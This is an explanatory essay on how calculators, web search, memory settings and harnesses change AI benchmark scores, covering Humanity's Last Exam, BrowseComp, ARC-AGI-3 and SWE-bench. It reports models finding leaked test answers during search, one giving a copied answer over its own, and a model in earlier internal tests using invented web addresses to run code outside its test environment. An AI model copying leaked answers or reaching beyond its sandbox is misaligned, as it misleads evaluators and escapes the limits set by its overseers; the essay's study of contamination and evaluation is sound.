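The new format lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 4.0 points, and the calling procedure lowered it by another 37.9. The working calculator raised it by 27.8, leaving it 14.1 points below the model's score with no tool. All three models did best with ordinary written working.

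The size of the middle loss depends on the experiment's design. A model that calls a dummy calculator has the extra work of making calls and also gets useless replies, which may mislead it. The third condition therefore probably overstates how much the calling procedure hurts performance, and overstates what the real calculator adds by the same amount. The overall loss doesn't have this problem, because it compares a working calculator with no calculator.

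Tools lowered scores even without distraction in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although they present distraction as the setting in which tools fail to help. On the original questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without the calculator and 75.4% with it, a larger gap than the average. The type of task mattered more than distraction. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, using tools lowered the three models' scores by only 0.6 to 2.5 points. The researchers suggest that a mistake in a chain of calculations spoils every later step, while a model answering a factual question can sometimes fall back on what it learned in training.

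The calculator couldn't make up for the loss because most of its apparent benefit was on problems that GPT-4.1-mini could already solve. The model got 780 problems right with the working calculator that it had got wrong with the dummy, but it also solved 744 of these (95%) with no tool.

Changes to the harness can recover some of the loss. Zhang and colleagues added a small program that can make the model take another step with the tool when it is about to answer. On a separate set of questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 51% to 69%, and having the model also review its calculations raised it to 75%. The model still scored higher without the calculator, at about 83%.

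These are small or older models working on easy sums, so the size of the tax is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. It is also consistent with o4-mini's gain on the AIME, because OpenAI had trained o4-mini to decide when to use tools, and the AIME includes calculations tedious enough for Python to prevent mistakes. But stronger models don't always gain from code either. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without tools on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. GPT-5's score rose slightly with tools, from 63.8% to 64.6%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 68.4% to 60.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that running code helps only if the model has first turned the problem into the right procedure.

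A low score with a tool is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task. An evaluator who tested GPT-4.1-mini only with a calculator would have underestimated its arithmetic by 14 points.

### Whether the model used the tool's output

Li and colleagues point out that a model can call a tool and then answer correctly without relying on the result. They therefore report *tool supportedness*, a measure of whether the final answer appears in the text that the tools returned. For mathematics, an equivalent number in a different form also counts.

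This measure catches a model that answers 832 after a program has printed an error message. It doesn't show whether the model needed the program. A model might find the three chains, work out 832 and run the enumeration only to check, and its answer would match the tool's output just as closely as the answer of a model that had no idea how to solve the problem. The measure can also miss real use. A model that ran the four small cases and extended the pattern to 300 would depend entirely on Python, but its answer, 776, would not appear in the output.

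Conversely, a model can fail to use a correct result. In one of their additional tests, Zhang and colleagues replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer to the whole problem. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.2%, less than it had scored with no tool.

An experimenter could learn more by planting a false result, as in the multiplication example. If the program prints 831 instead of 832 and the model still answers 832, the model has another way to reach the answer, and the experimenter can then ask it for the argument.

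## Looking up the answer: Humanity's Last Exam and web search

A Python interpreter computes from what the model gives it, while a search engine brings in facts that other people have written down, sometimes including the answer to the test question. A higher score with search may therefore mean that a model is good at research, or only that somebody had put the answers online.

### How a model searches

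Suppose a user asks how many days after Ada Lovelace's death Alan Turing was born. A model with search might go about it like this:

1. It writes a query, such as "Ada Lovelace date of death".
2. The search engine returns a ranked list of web addresses, each with a short extract.
3. The model chooses a page, and the harness fetches the text.
4. The model picks out the passage it needs, which gives 27 November 1852.
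5. It repeats the process for Turing, who was born on 23 June 1912.
6. It combines the two dates with what it already knows about the calendar, and answers 21,757.

The last step depends on the model's own knowledge. If it forgot that 1900 was not a leap year, it would answer 21,758.

A model can succeed with search in different ways:

- **Finding a fact:** a page states Turing's date of birth, and the model reads it.
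- **Combining facts:** the model works out 21,757 from the two dates, although no page it read contains that number.
- **Finding the test's own answer:** someone has posted the quiz online, and the model reads 21,757 beside the question.

A marker who sees only the final number can't tell whether the model combined the dates or copied the answer. The model might also have known both dates already and used the search only to confirm them.

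### An exam meant to resist searching

Models had begun to score over 90% on popular academic tests, which left little room to measure further progress. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a harder test of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. Subject experts wrote the questions. Each question has a definite, easily checked answer but "cannot be quickly answered via internet retrieval".

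Search can still help with questions like these. A model may look up an obscure definition or measurement and do the rest of the reasoning itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives scores with and without tools for three models:

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
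| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

The tools helped the weakest model most. They narrowed the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from 4.3 points to 1.4, perhaps because Opus 5 could look up some facts that Fable 5.1 could supply without tools. The gains are also smaller than they used to be. In 2025, web access raised the score of xAI's Grok 4 from 25.4% to 38.6%.

The models could run code as well as search the web, so search may not account for the whole gain in the table. They could also fetch pages and call tools from within their programs. Anthropic let them fetch only web addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. In earlier internal tests, a model that could make up its own addresses had been able to use outside services to run code beyond its test environment.

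Anthropic also blocked more than 70 websites and individual pages. The list includes:

- the exam's own website;
- Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets, and several copies of it;
- homework sites such as Course Hero;
- web archives and a translation service, which can display pages from a blocked site;
- particular papers, blog posts and social media posts that discuss the exam.

Claude Opus 5 then read every transcript and flagged any in which the model seemed to have found an answer in a source about the exam. Anthropic marked the answer as incorrect in each confirmed case.

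Other developers publish less. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 57.2% with tools but none without. That is lower than Fable 5.1's score *without* tools, but a single score doesn't show whether Astra knew less, searched less well or worked under stricter conditions. Weak searching seems unlikely to be the reason. On BrowseComp, a test of search, the same announcement lists 91.5% for Astra and 90.8% for Opus 5, yet Opus 5 beat Astra by more than six points on Humanity's Last Exam.

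Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists the full exam as a legacy test on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its main index uses HLE-Diamond, a version with 500 questions that emphasise reasoning and 500 that emphasise knowledge. Models get one attempt and no tools, so they can't look up the answers during the test, but the questions are public and could still get into their training data.

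### When the answers are online

AI researchers call a test *contaminated* when its questions or answers reach the model. This usually happens in training, but a model with search can also come across them during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three search systems from the company Perplexity did so. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, recorded every source the systems retrieved while answering Humanity's Last Exam.

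Each system reached a copy of the exam on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. The official copy there has restricted access, but other users had uploaded their own. Some of these users had removed the marker text that helps AI developers keep the questions out of training data. In one run, a system worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the exam, and gave that instead.

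The systems did better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10% for Sonar Pro and 20% for Sonar Deep Research. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is much better evidence that the copies had helped.

A fall of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by only about half a point, while search as a whole roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score. However, the researchers looked only for certain Hugging Face addresses, so they would have missed answers on blogs, in papers or on other sites.

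Limiting the search to pages published before the exam came out lowered scores, but they stayed well above those without search. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from pages that couldn't have been copies of the exam. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the date filter could miss pages with no recorded date, and some question writers may have taken their material from the web.

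Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the contents of the pages as well as their addresses. They gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi DeepResearch, a search system from Alibaba, and had another model judge whether each page revealed the answer. The system found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but to only 23 of the 2,450 questions in MedXpertQA.

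Search raised the system's score on MedXpertQA from 28.5% to 40.6%. Even if all 23 of those answers turned a failure into a success, they would explain only about one of the 12 points. The judge probably missed some leaks, but on another set it caught 83% of the leaks people had identified, so missed leaks are unlikely to explain the rest. On MedMCQA the score rose 15 points, and leaked answers could account for much of that.

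Wang and colleagues used 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They report that contamination can inflate scores on the exam's biology and chemistry questions by up to 4%, but the evidence for this is weaker. The system scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches turned up no suspicious addresses. The two scores cover different sets of questions, and a gap this size in such a small sample could easily be chance. Search raised the system's correct answers from 23 to 37, but it found a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions.

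### Claude and the BrowseComp answers

BrowseComp questions describe a person, work or event through scattered clues, and the model has to search for something that fits them all. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some answers in unintended ways, including by using leaked material. An improved detector flagged 11 such cases in a run where several copies of the model worked together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the system still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

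A similar correction lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 82.62% to 82.07%. When Anthropic removed the leaks, the system got five of the 11 flagged questions right.

The corrections barely changed the scores, but the incident shows a weakness of blocklists. Whoever writes one has to guess where the answers might be, and a model that searches well is likely to find places they didn't think of. Keeping answers out of reach in a public search test therefore gets harder as models get better at searching.

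A model that reads a leaked answer may have been able to work it out anyway. The repeated runs suggest that Opus 4.6 could have done so in most of the flagged cases. Marking all such answers wrong, as Anthropic did on Humanity's Last Exam, can therefore make the score too low. Running the questions again without the leak is fairer, but it takes longer and gives the model a second attempt.

### Knowing and finding out

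We give people credit for finding things. A lawyer who tracks down the right precedent has done skilled work, even if the lawyer didn't already know the case. Supporters of tool-assisted scores can say the same of a model that chooses good queries, rejects bad sources and puts together an answer that no single page contains.

There is good evidence that models differ in this skill. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave several models the same harness and search tools on BrowseComp, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Search raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. The final scores were close, but MiniMax had known more of the answers without searching. DeepSeek had more room to improve, but its gain was also larger relative to that room, equal to 62% of the questions it had missed without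 tools, compared with 51% for MiniMax.

Sceptics reply that a score achieved with search reflects knowledge held on the web rather than in the model. Unlike Otto, who wrote the address in his notebook himself, the model usually played no part in producing what it finds. People overrate their own knowledge after searching, and they can easily overrate a model's in the same way.

In a related objection, Han and colleagues argue that exams such as Humanity's Last Exam give no marks for searching well, and that a model can answer many of the questions without searching. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, turning search on or off made almost no difference for the systems they tested. They recommend judging search systems on tasks that require new or hard-to-find information.

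Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates *knowing* from *being able to find out*. Fable 5.1's 60.9% is evidence of what the network knows and can work out by itself, while its 65.0% shows what the system can find out with search and code.

But a model's gain from search depends partly on what it already knows. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s tests, more than half of the models' queries contained key information that had first appeared in their own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved. A model often guessed an answer and then searched for support. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has fewer good guesses to check.

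In a further experiment, the models could search a fixed collection of documents, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. On average, the models solved 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% without search. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a sign that models use search to confirm what they already believe, and end up with wrong answers when they can't.

That may be right, but the experiment was harsh. The collection still contained documents chosen because they looked relevant, and these could have misled a careful reader too. A researcher may also be right to drop a hunch after finding no support for it, even if it would have been marked correct. Still, the result shows that when the models searched, they could not be relied on to give answers they would have got right without searching.

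### New facts and altered pages

Questions about events after a model's training can separate memory from search. *LiveBrowseComp* consists of 335 such questions, written by people. Each depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the test was made, such as a sports result or an earthquake record. The writers made sure that the answer did not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question.

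Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, they scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets, so the drop is probably not due to harder questions. It suggests that much of the success on BrowseComp depended on what the models already knew. Correct answers on the new questions are better evidence that a model can find information.

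The test came out in May 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs to June. The model may have learned some of the answers in training, so a test of this kind needs new questions every few months.

A stricter test would use questions whose answers are unpublished but can be worked out from available facts. The question about Lovelace and Turing may be one, and an examiner could produce thousands more by pairing unrelated dates. These would rule out copying, but they would test only simple ways of combining facts. Experts would have to write harder questions, and the answers would no longer be unpublished once someone posted the test.

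Experimenters can also change the pages, much as they might plant a false product in the multiplication example. Suppose they alter every page the model can reach to say that Turing was born in 1913. A model that relies on what it reads will answer 22,122. If it still answers 21,757, it must have got the real date from its training. If they alter only one page, the right answer could also mean that the model compared its sources. Following the false pages isn't always a fault, since a good researcher would also be misled about an obscure fact if every source agreed.

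To catch copying, testers could leave the facts alone and plant a copy of the test that gives the wrong answer, 21,767. A model that trusts the copy will repeat the mistake, while one that works from the two dates will not. The same method would work on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that gave the planted answer would show that it had found the exam, but not that it could solve the question.

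## The ARC-AGI-3 dispute over which harness measures the model

In July 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests for AI systems, disagreed about how much of its own earlier thinking a model should be able to keep during ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games. When ARC Prize later ran one model with each of two kinds of memory, the model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

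### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, but must work out by trial and error what these actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so neither general knowledge nor quick reactions should help much.

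*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes how the ARC Prize Foundation set the human standard. The foundation paid members of the public to play, ten to each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not get full marks. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

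The score for each level is (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of moves the AI took and *h* is the number that a typical successful person took. If the person needed 10 moves and the AI needed 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third, so a model that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck scores only about 7% for the game. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think or run a program for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

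### Why ARC Prize excluded harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and described this as testing without a harness.

ARC Prize's main reason was that designers can put their own intelligence into a harness, for example by writing in strategies for this kind of game or supplying exactly the tools they know will help. A high score would then partly reflect how well the designers understood the games. ARC Prize demonstrated the extreme case with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. It wanted the test to show how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. People tested at its centre had no briefing or tools, and it thought an AGI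 should not need them either.

ARC Prize also had some experimental evidence. Researchers built harnesses with access to only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search the record of its past moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

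ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids, since it got nearly full marks once it had the right help. It also concluded that harnesses were a poor way to measure progress towards AGI, because success on games their designers had seen did not carry over to new ones. The example fits this second conclusion badly, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked from, and the harness helped with one but not the other. This is good evidence that a harness can help very unevenly, but not that it helps only with games its designers already know.

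The official test also had a harness in the ordinary sense, since software had to send each grid to the model, pass on its move and decide what it would see on the next turn. In the March version, ARC Prize told the model in the prompt that its entire reply would carry over. By about the start of June, when it posted *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had rewritten the prompt to invite the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize now calls this set-up the *Standard harness*.

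ARC Prize ranks other harnesses separately on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which consists mostly of unverified scores on the public games. In May, ARC Prize itself entered a version of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, which scored 5.2% even though it had memory and could run code.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

At first, ARC Prize blamed the low official scores on the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reviewed 160 recorded games along with the models' reasoning and found that the models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. For instance, a model might see that one key rotated an object, but not that it should rotate the object to match a target. GPT-5.5 also struggled to settle on a theory. In one game it correctly described a mirror effect, but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the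 Tower of Hanoi.

OpenAI offered another explanation after its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, describes two features of the official harness that made it hard for the model to learn.

OpenAI's models think in private messages before they reply, and the harness deleted these messages after every move. Suppose a model presses a key, sees a block turn, and reasons that the block has to match a shape at the top of the screen and needs two more turns to do so. On its next move, the model can see the new grid, its past moves and any brief notes it put in its reply. If it noted only that the key turns the block, it has to work out the rest again. *Retained reasoning*, a setting in OpenAI's programming interface, keeps the private messages in the conversation.

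Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids. In a long game, the model would lose the early moves in which it had discovered the rules. A second setting, *compaction*, summarises the conversation when it gets too long, so the model can keep the main points of what it has learned.

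With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning. OpenAI argues that tests "rarely measure models in isolation", because a score also depends on the prompt, the harness and the interface settings.

This explanation fits much of what ARC Prize had seen in May. A player who lost its train of thought after each move would notice what the keys did but have trouble forming a plan. Forgetting can't explain all the failures, though. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly decided that clicking moved its character to a new place, and it remembered this mistake and kept building on it in the next level.

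### Public games and semi-private games

Sol's scores of 7.8% and 38.3% come from different games as well as different harnesses. ARC Prize publishes 25 of the 135 games, uses another 55 for its official scores, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. It calls the games used for official scores *semi-private* because it has to send them to the AI companies' servers to test their models. Comparing 7.8% with 38.3% makes it look as if the two settings multiplied Sol's score by about five. On the same games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of just under three.

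The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compares scores earned under different conditions. It compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had announced five days before OpenAI's analysis. Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games in the official harness, while Sol earned its score on the public games with OpenAI's settings, so we can't tell from these scores which model plays better.

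There is also no reliable way to convert scores on the public games into scores on the semi-private games, or the reverse. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games "materially easier", but the organization now describes them as harder in its *Official Testing Policy* and expects models to score higher on the semi-private games. Sol officially scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which fits the paper better, but one model's scores aren't enough to show which description is right.

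### Chollet's distinction

ARC Prize replied that it used the same method for every company to keep comparisons fair. According to Noqta, it wanted each row of its main leaderboard to represent a model and its reasoning settings, not a full agent like Codex or Claude Code. But The Decoder reports that ARC Prize may have been using an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. If so, treating the two companies the same way put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

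François Chollet, who designed the test and co-founded ARC Prize, then conceded part of OpenAI's case. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built to solve the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

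This rule depends on why somebody built a feature and who can use it, not on whether the feature belongs to the model. It therefore directly addresses ARC Prize's original worry about the designers' intelligence. OpenAI built compaction for long conversations of every kind, so it is unlikely to contain anyone's ideas about how to win these games.

Chollet's rule is harder to apply to general-purpose software than to a setting such as compaction. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building AI agents, report that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in their ordinary harness. They presumably used the public games, since outsiders don't have the others. If the harness contains nothing specific to ARC-AGI-3, it serves the rule's purpose as well as compaction does, but it is the kind of full agent that ARC Prize wanted to keep off its main leaderboard.

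### Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the score and cost for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

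| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

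*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the worst result with the adapter is 34 points higher than the best without it. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished 3.66 times faster. ARC Prize does not average its scores over several runs, so differences of a point or two within the adapter column may be due to chance.

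Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, but Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. One possible explanation is that the harness keeps the model's replies but not its private reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model has to do all its thinking in its reply, so that thinking is kept, whereas at low effort it loses the part it does in private.

The bottom row also makes it unclear which setting helped. If Astra produced no private reasoning, the retained-reasoning setting had nothing to keep, so the 61.5-point gain in that row must have come mostly from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. OpenAI's July result doesn't separate the two settings either, because OpenAI reported only their combined effect.

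Constantin reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Many people compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and Constantin's own publication did the same. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the new model accounts for 55 points of the difference and the adapter for the other 37.

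Adding the adapter first and the new model second would probably give a different split, as with the model and the Python interpreter in the multiplication example. ARC Prize has not published a score for Sol with the adapter on these games, but Sol's 38.3% on the public games suggests that keeping its memory would not have brought it close to 99.9%. Constantin's headline is therefore only half right. The same network scored far higher because of the harness, but a weaker network would probably not have scored 99.9% with that harness.

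ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score, because it thinks that they answer different questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all work through the same minimal interface, and the adapter shows how well each one does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The choice can change the ranking. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these Standard scores from the results that the foundation released on 4 December:

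| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without the harness used. That is too high to be Fable's Standard score, so Fable presumably achieved it with an adapter. *Results* also lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, so a reader who took the numbers at face value would make the comparison that Constantin warns against.

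The scores with memory features are now too close to the maximum to separate the best models, much like AIME scores with Python. The Standard scores still differ widely, but some of the difference may reflect how well each model performs without the memory it normally has. Gemini 4 Argon gains 48 points from its adapter and Fable 5.2 gains 17, which leaves their scores almost equal.

### Programs that Astra wrote for itself

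ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more powerful harness called PRO-LONG, which gave it a sandbox where it could write and run code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through. It then wrote others to handle combat and predict how patrols would behave, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

ARC Prize says that these results reflect "the combined performance of the model and its tools". Its reason is that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so comparing the two would be unfair. That objection doesn't show that the interpreter deserves the credit for the results. Astra worked out the rules of each game and turned them into programs. This is harder than writing the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi, because no textbook contains the rules of an unpublished game.

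Code has a particular advantage under this scoring rule. Once a program can simulate a level correctly, it can try thousands of routes without making a move in the game, and the model then plays only the best one. A person can also plan ahead without making moves, but can't keep track of thousands of positions. A very efficient solution from PRO-LONG may therefore show that the model understood the rules and the interpreter did the planning.

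However, Astra didn't need code to play efficiently. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it took fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels. It also kept notes in its own shorthand. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two moving parts. The notes served some of the same purposes as the programs in PRO-LONG, but Astra had to carry out every step itself.

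### Memory as a tool or as part of the model

Retained reasoning only keeps the model's own earlier text where the model can read it. It adds no new information and does no calculation, whereas a Python interpreter works out something the model has not, and the model has to decide to call it. Compaction is less clear, because something has to decide what goes into the summary. That decision is the model's own work if the model writes the summary, but if a separate program writes it, part of the reasoning happens outside the model.

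If "the model" means only the trained network, neither harness gives an unaided score for it. The network has no memory of a game and starts each turn with only the text that the harness sends it. Without a record of earlier moves, it could hardly learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, so every ARC-AGI-3 score depends on some memory from outside the network. The Standard harness supplies notes and recent moves, and the adapter supplies more. The dispute is about which kind of memory to hold fixed.

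OpenAI's best argument is that its models learned to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so deleting it tests them under conditions they were not built for. That test can still be useful, but a low score is weak evidence that the model can't learn a new game. If the adapter counts as a background condition in Harding and Sharadin's sense, Astra has the capability to solve these games, and it scored 62.7% without the adapter because it couldn't use that capability as well.

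ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a real AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Otto relies on his notebook in much the same way. In the Standard harness, a model has to write down whatever it will need on the next turn, and an important omission may not become apparent until later. Deciding what to write down is a skill that people with good memories rarely have to test.

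The comparison with people, which ARC Prize used against the code sandbox, favours OpenAI here. Human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next and had no scratch pad, whereas the Standard harness gives the model written notes and takes away its private thoughts. The adapter is closer to what people had but not equivalent, because a stored message stays exactly as the model wrote it, while a person's memory of a plan fades.

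Where a memory comes from also matters. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games when it started with no notes and 96.42 when it had notes written by GPT-5.6. Most of that gain came from what another model had already learned. The higher score shows that Gemini can follow good notes, which may be all a business needs, but not that it can work out an unfamiliar game. Retained reasoning doesn't have this problem, because the model can only remember what it worked out itself.

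### Tools behind the interface

ARC Prize can control what its own software sends to a model, but not everything that happens afterwards. It reaches commercial models through an *API*, an interface that accepts text and returns a response generated on the provider's computers. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize does not switch on code execution or web search, but its *ARC-AGI-3* paper concedes that models may be using tools of their own behind the API, which it calls a "blackbox".

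The paper also predicts that the best ideas from outside harnesses will move behind the API. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. In ARC Prize's account, this began as a harness that outside researchers put around GPT-3, and OpenAI later developed it into o1, a model that wrote out its steps without being told to.

Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. In May, a harness called DreamTeam scored 38.1% on the public games. Its six agents had fixed roles, shared files, and built a working program of each game's rules. Two months later, Sol scored 38.3% on the same games with two API settings. Sol may also have been a stronger model than the one in DreamTeam, so the settings may not account for the whole score. But a developer no longer needed such an elaborate harness to reach it.

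This makes it harder to say what a model's score measures. By Harding and Sharadin's rule of thumb, retained reasoning would become part of the model if a company kept it automatically and testers could not turn this off, because every evaluation would then include it. The same would be true of a hidden Python interpreter, so whether the interpreter was a tool or part of the model would depend on how the company designed its product.

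Chollet's rule also becomes harder to enforce. A tester can read a public harness to see whether it contains strategies for ARC-AGI-3, but can't inspect software on a company's servers. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it already describes that reasoning as "opaque". With the Standard harness, anyone can read the notes a model carried forward and see what it had understood.

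Outsiders can look for signs of hidden tools. If a model instantly multiplied twelve-digit numbers without mistakes or visible working, it would probably be using an interpreter. That would be a reason to ask the company, but it wouldn't show which tools, if any, the model had used during a particular game.

ARC Prize's own competition avoids the problem because entrants must publish their solutions, which have to run without an internet connection. Entrants can use tools freely. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize, for the best entry up to the end of June, to Tufa Labs, whose small open-source model played by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the competition with 72.56%. That score is for a whole system, but anyone can check what the system contains. The Standard scores of commercial models are supposed to exclude tools, but outsiders have to trust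 the companies that they do.

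## Coding agents: the same model in different harnesses

Researchers who study coding agents have gone further than ARC Prize in separating the model from the harness. A coding agent is a model whose harness lets it read and edit files and run programs. SWE-bench, the best-known family of benchmarks, uses bugs that people reported in open-source projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests.

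Harnesses vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, a command line, while Claude Code gives it 43 tools. Yet mini-SWE-agent's developers report SWE-bench scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The scores come from different models at different dates, so they don't show that the harness is unimportant. Measuring its effect requires keeping the model fixed and changing the harness.

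### Two models in two harnesses

A fuller experiment runs several models in several harnesses on the same tasks, and repeats every run. Suppose it gives these invented scores:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 60% | 65% | 62.5% |

Averaged across the two harnesses, model B scores 25 points more than model A. The rich harness raises the models' average score by 5 points, but it raises model A's score by 20 and lowers model B's by 10. Someone who had tested only model A would recommend the wrong harness for model B.

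Statisticians call this an *interaction*, because the effect of the harness depends on the model. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures it by subtracting the model's average and the harness's average from a pair's score, then adding the overall average. For model A in the rich harness, this gives 60 − 50 − 65 + 62.5 = 7.5. The pair scores 7.5 points higher than the averages for its model and harness would predict.

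*MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests models on medical tasks, divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and chance differences between runs. In the invented table, the model moves each score 12.5 points from the overall average, the harness moves it 2.5 and the interaction 7.5. Variation is proportional to the squares of these numbers, so the model accounts for 71% of it, the harness for 3% and the interaction for 26%. *MedicalHarness* adds the interaction to the harness's share, which would raise that share to 29% here, but one could just as well add it to the model's share, raising that to 97%.

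These percentages also depend on which models and harnesses the experimenter picked. If model A scored 10% in both harnesses, the model's share would rise to 99%, even though the harnesses hadn't changed. Macmillan's textbook illustration *A geometric analogy to heritability* uses rectangles to explain the problem. It makes no sense to say that a rectangle's area comes more from its length than from its width, but the *differences* in area within a group of rectangles may come mostly from their lengths. Northcott, building on a 1974 article by the biologist Richard Lewontin, argues that dividing up variation is a poor way to measure the strength of causes.

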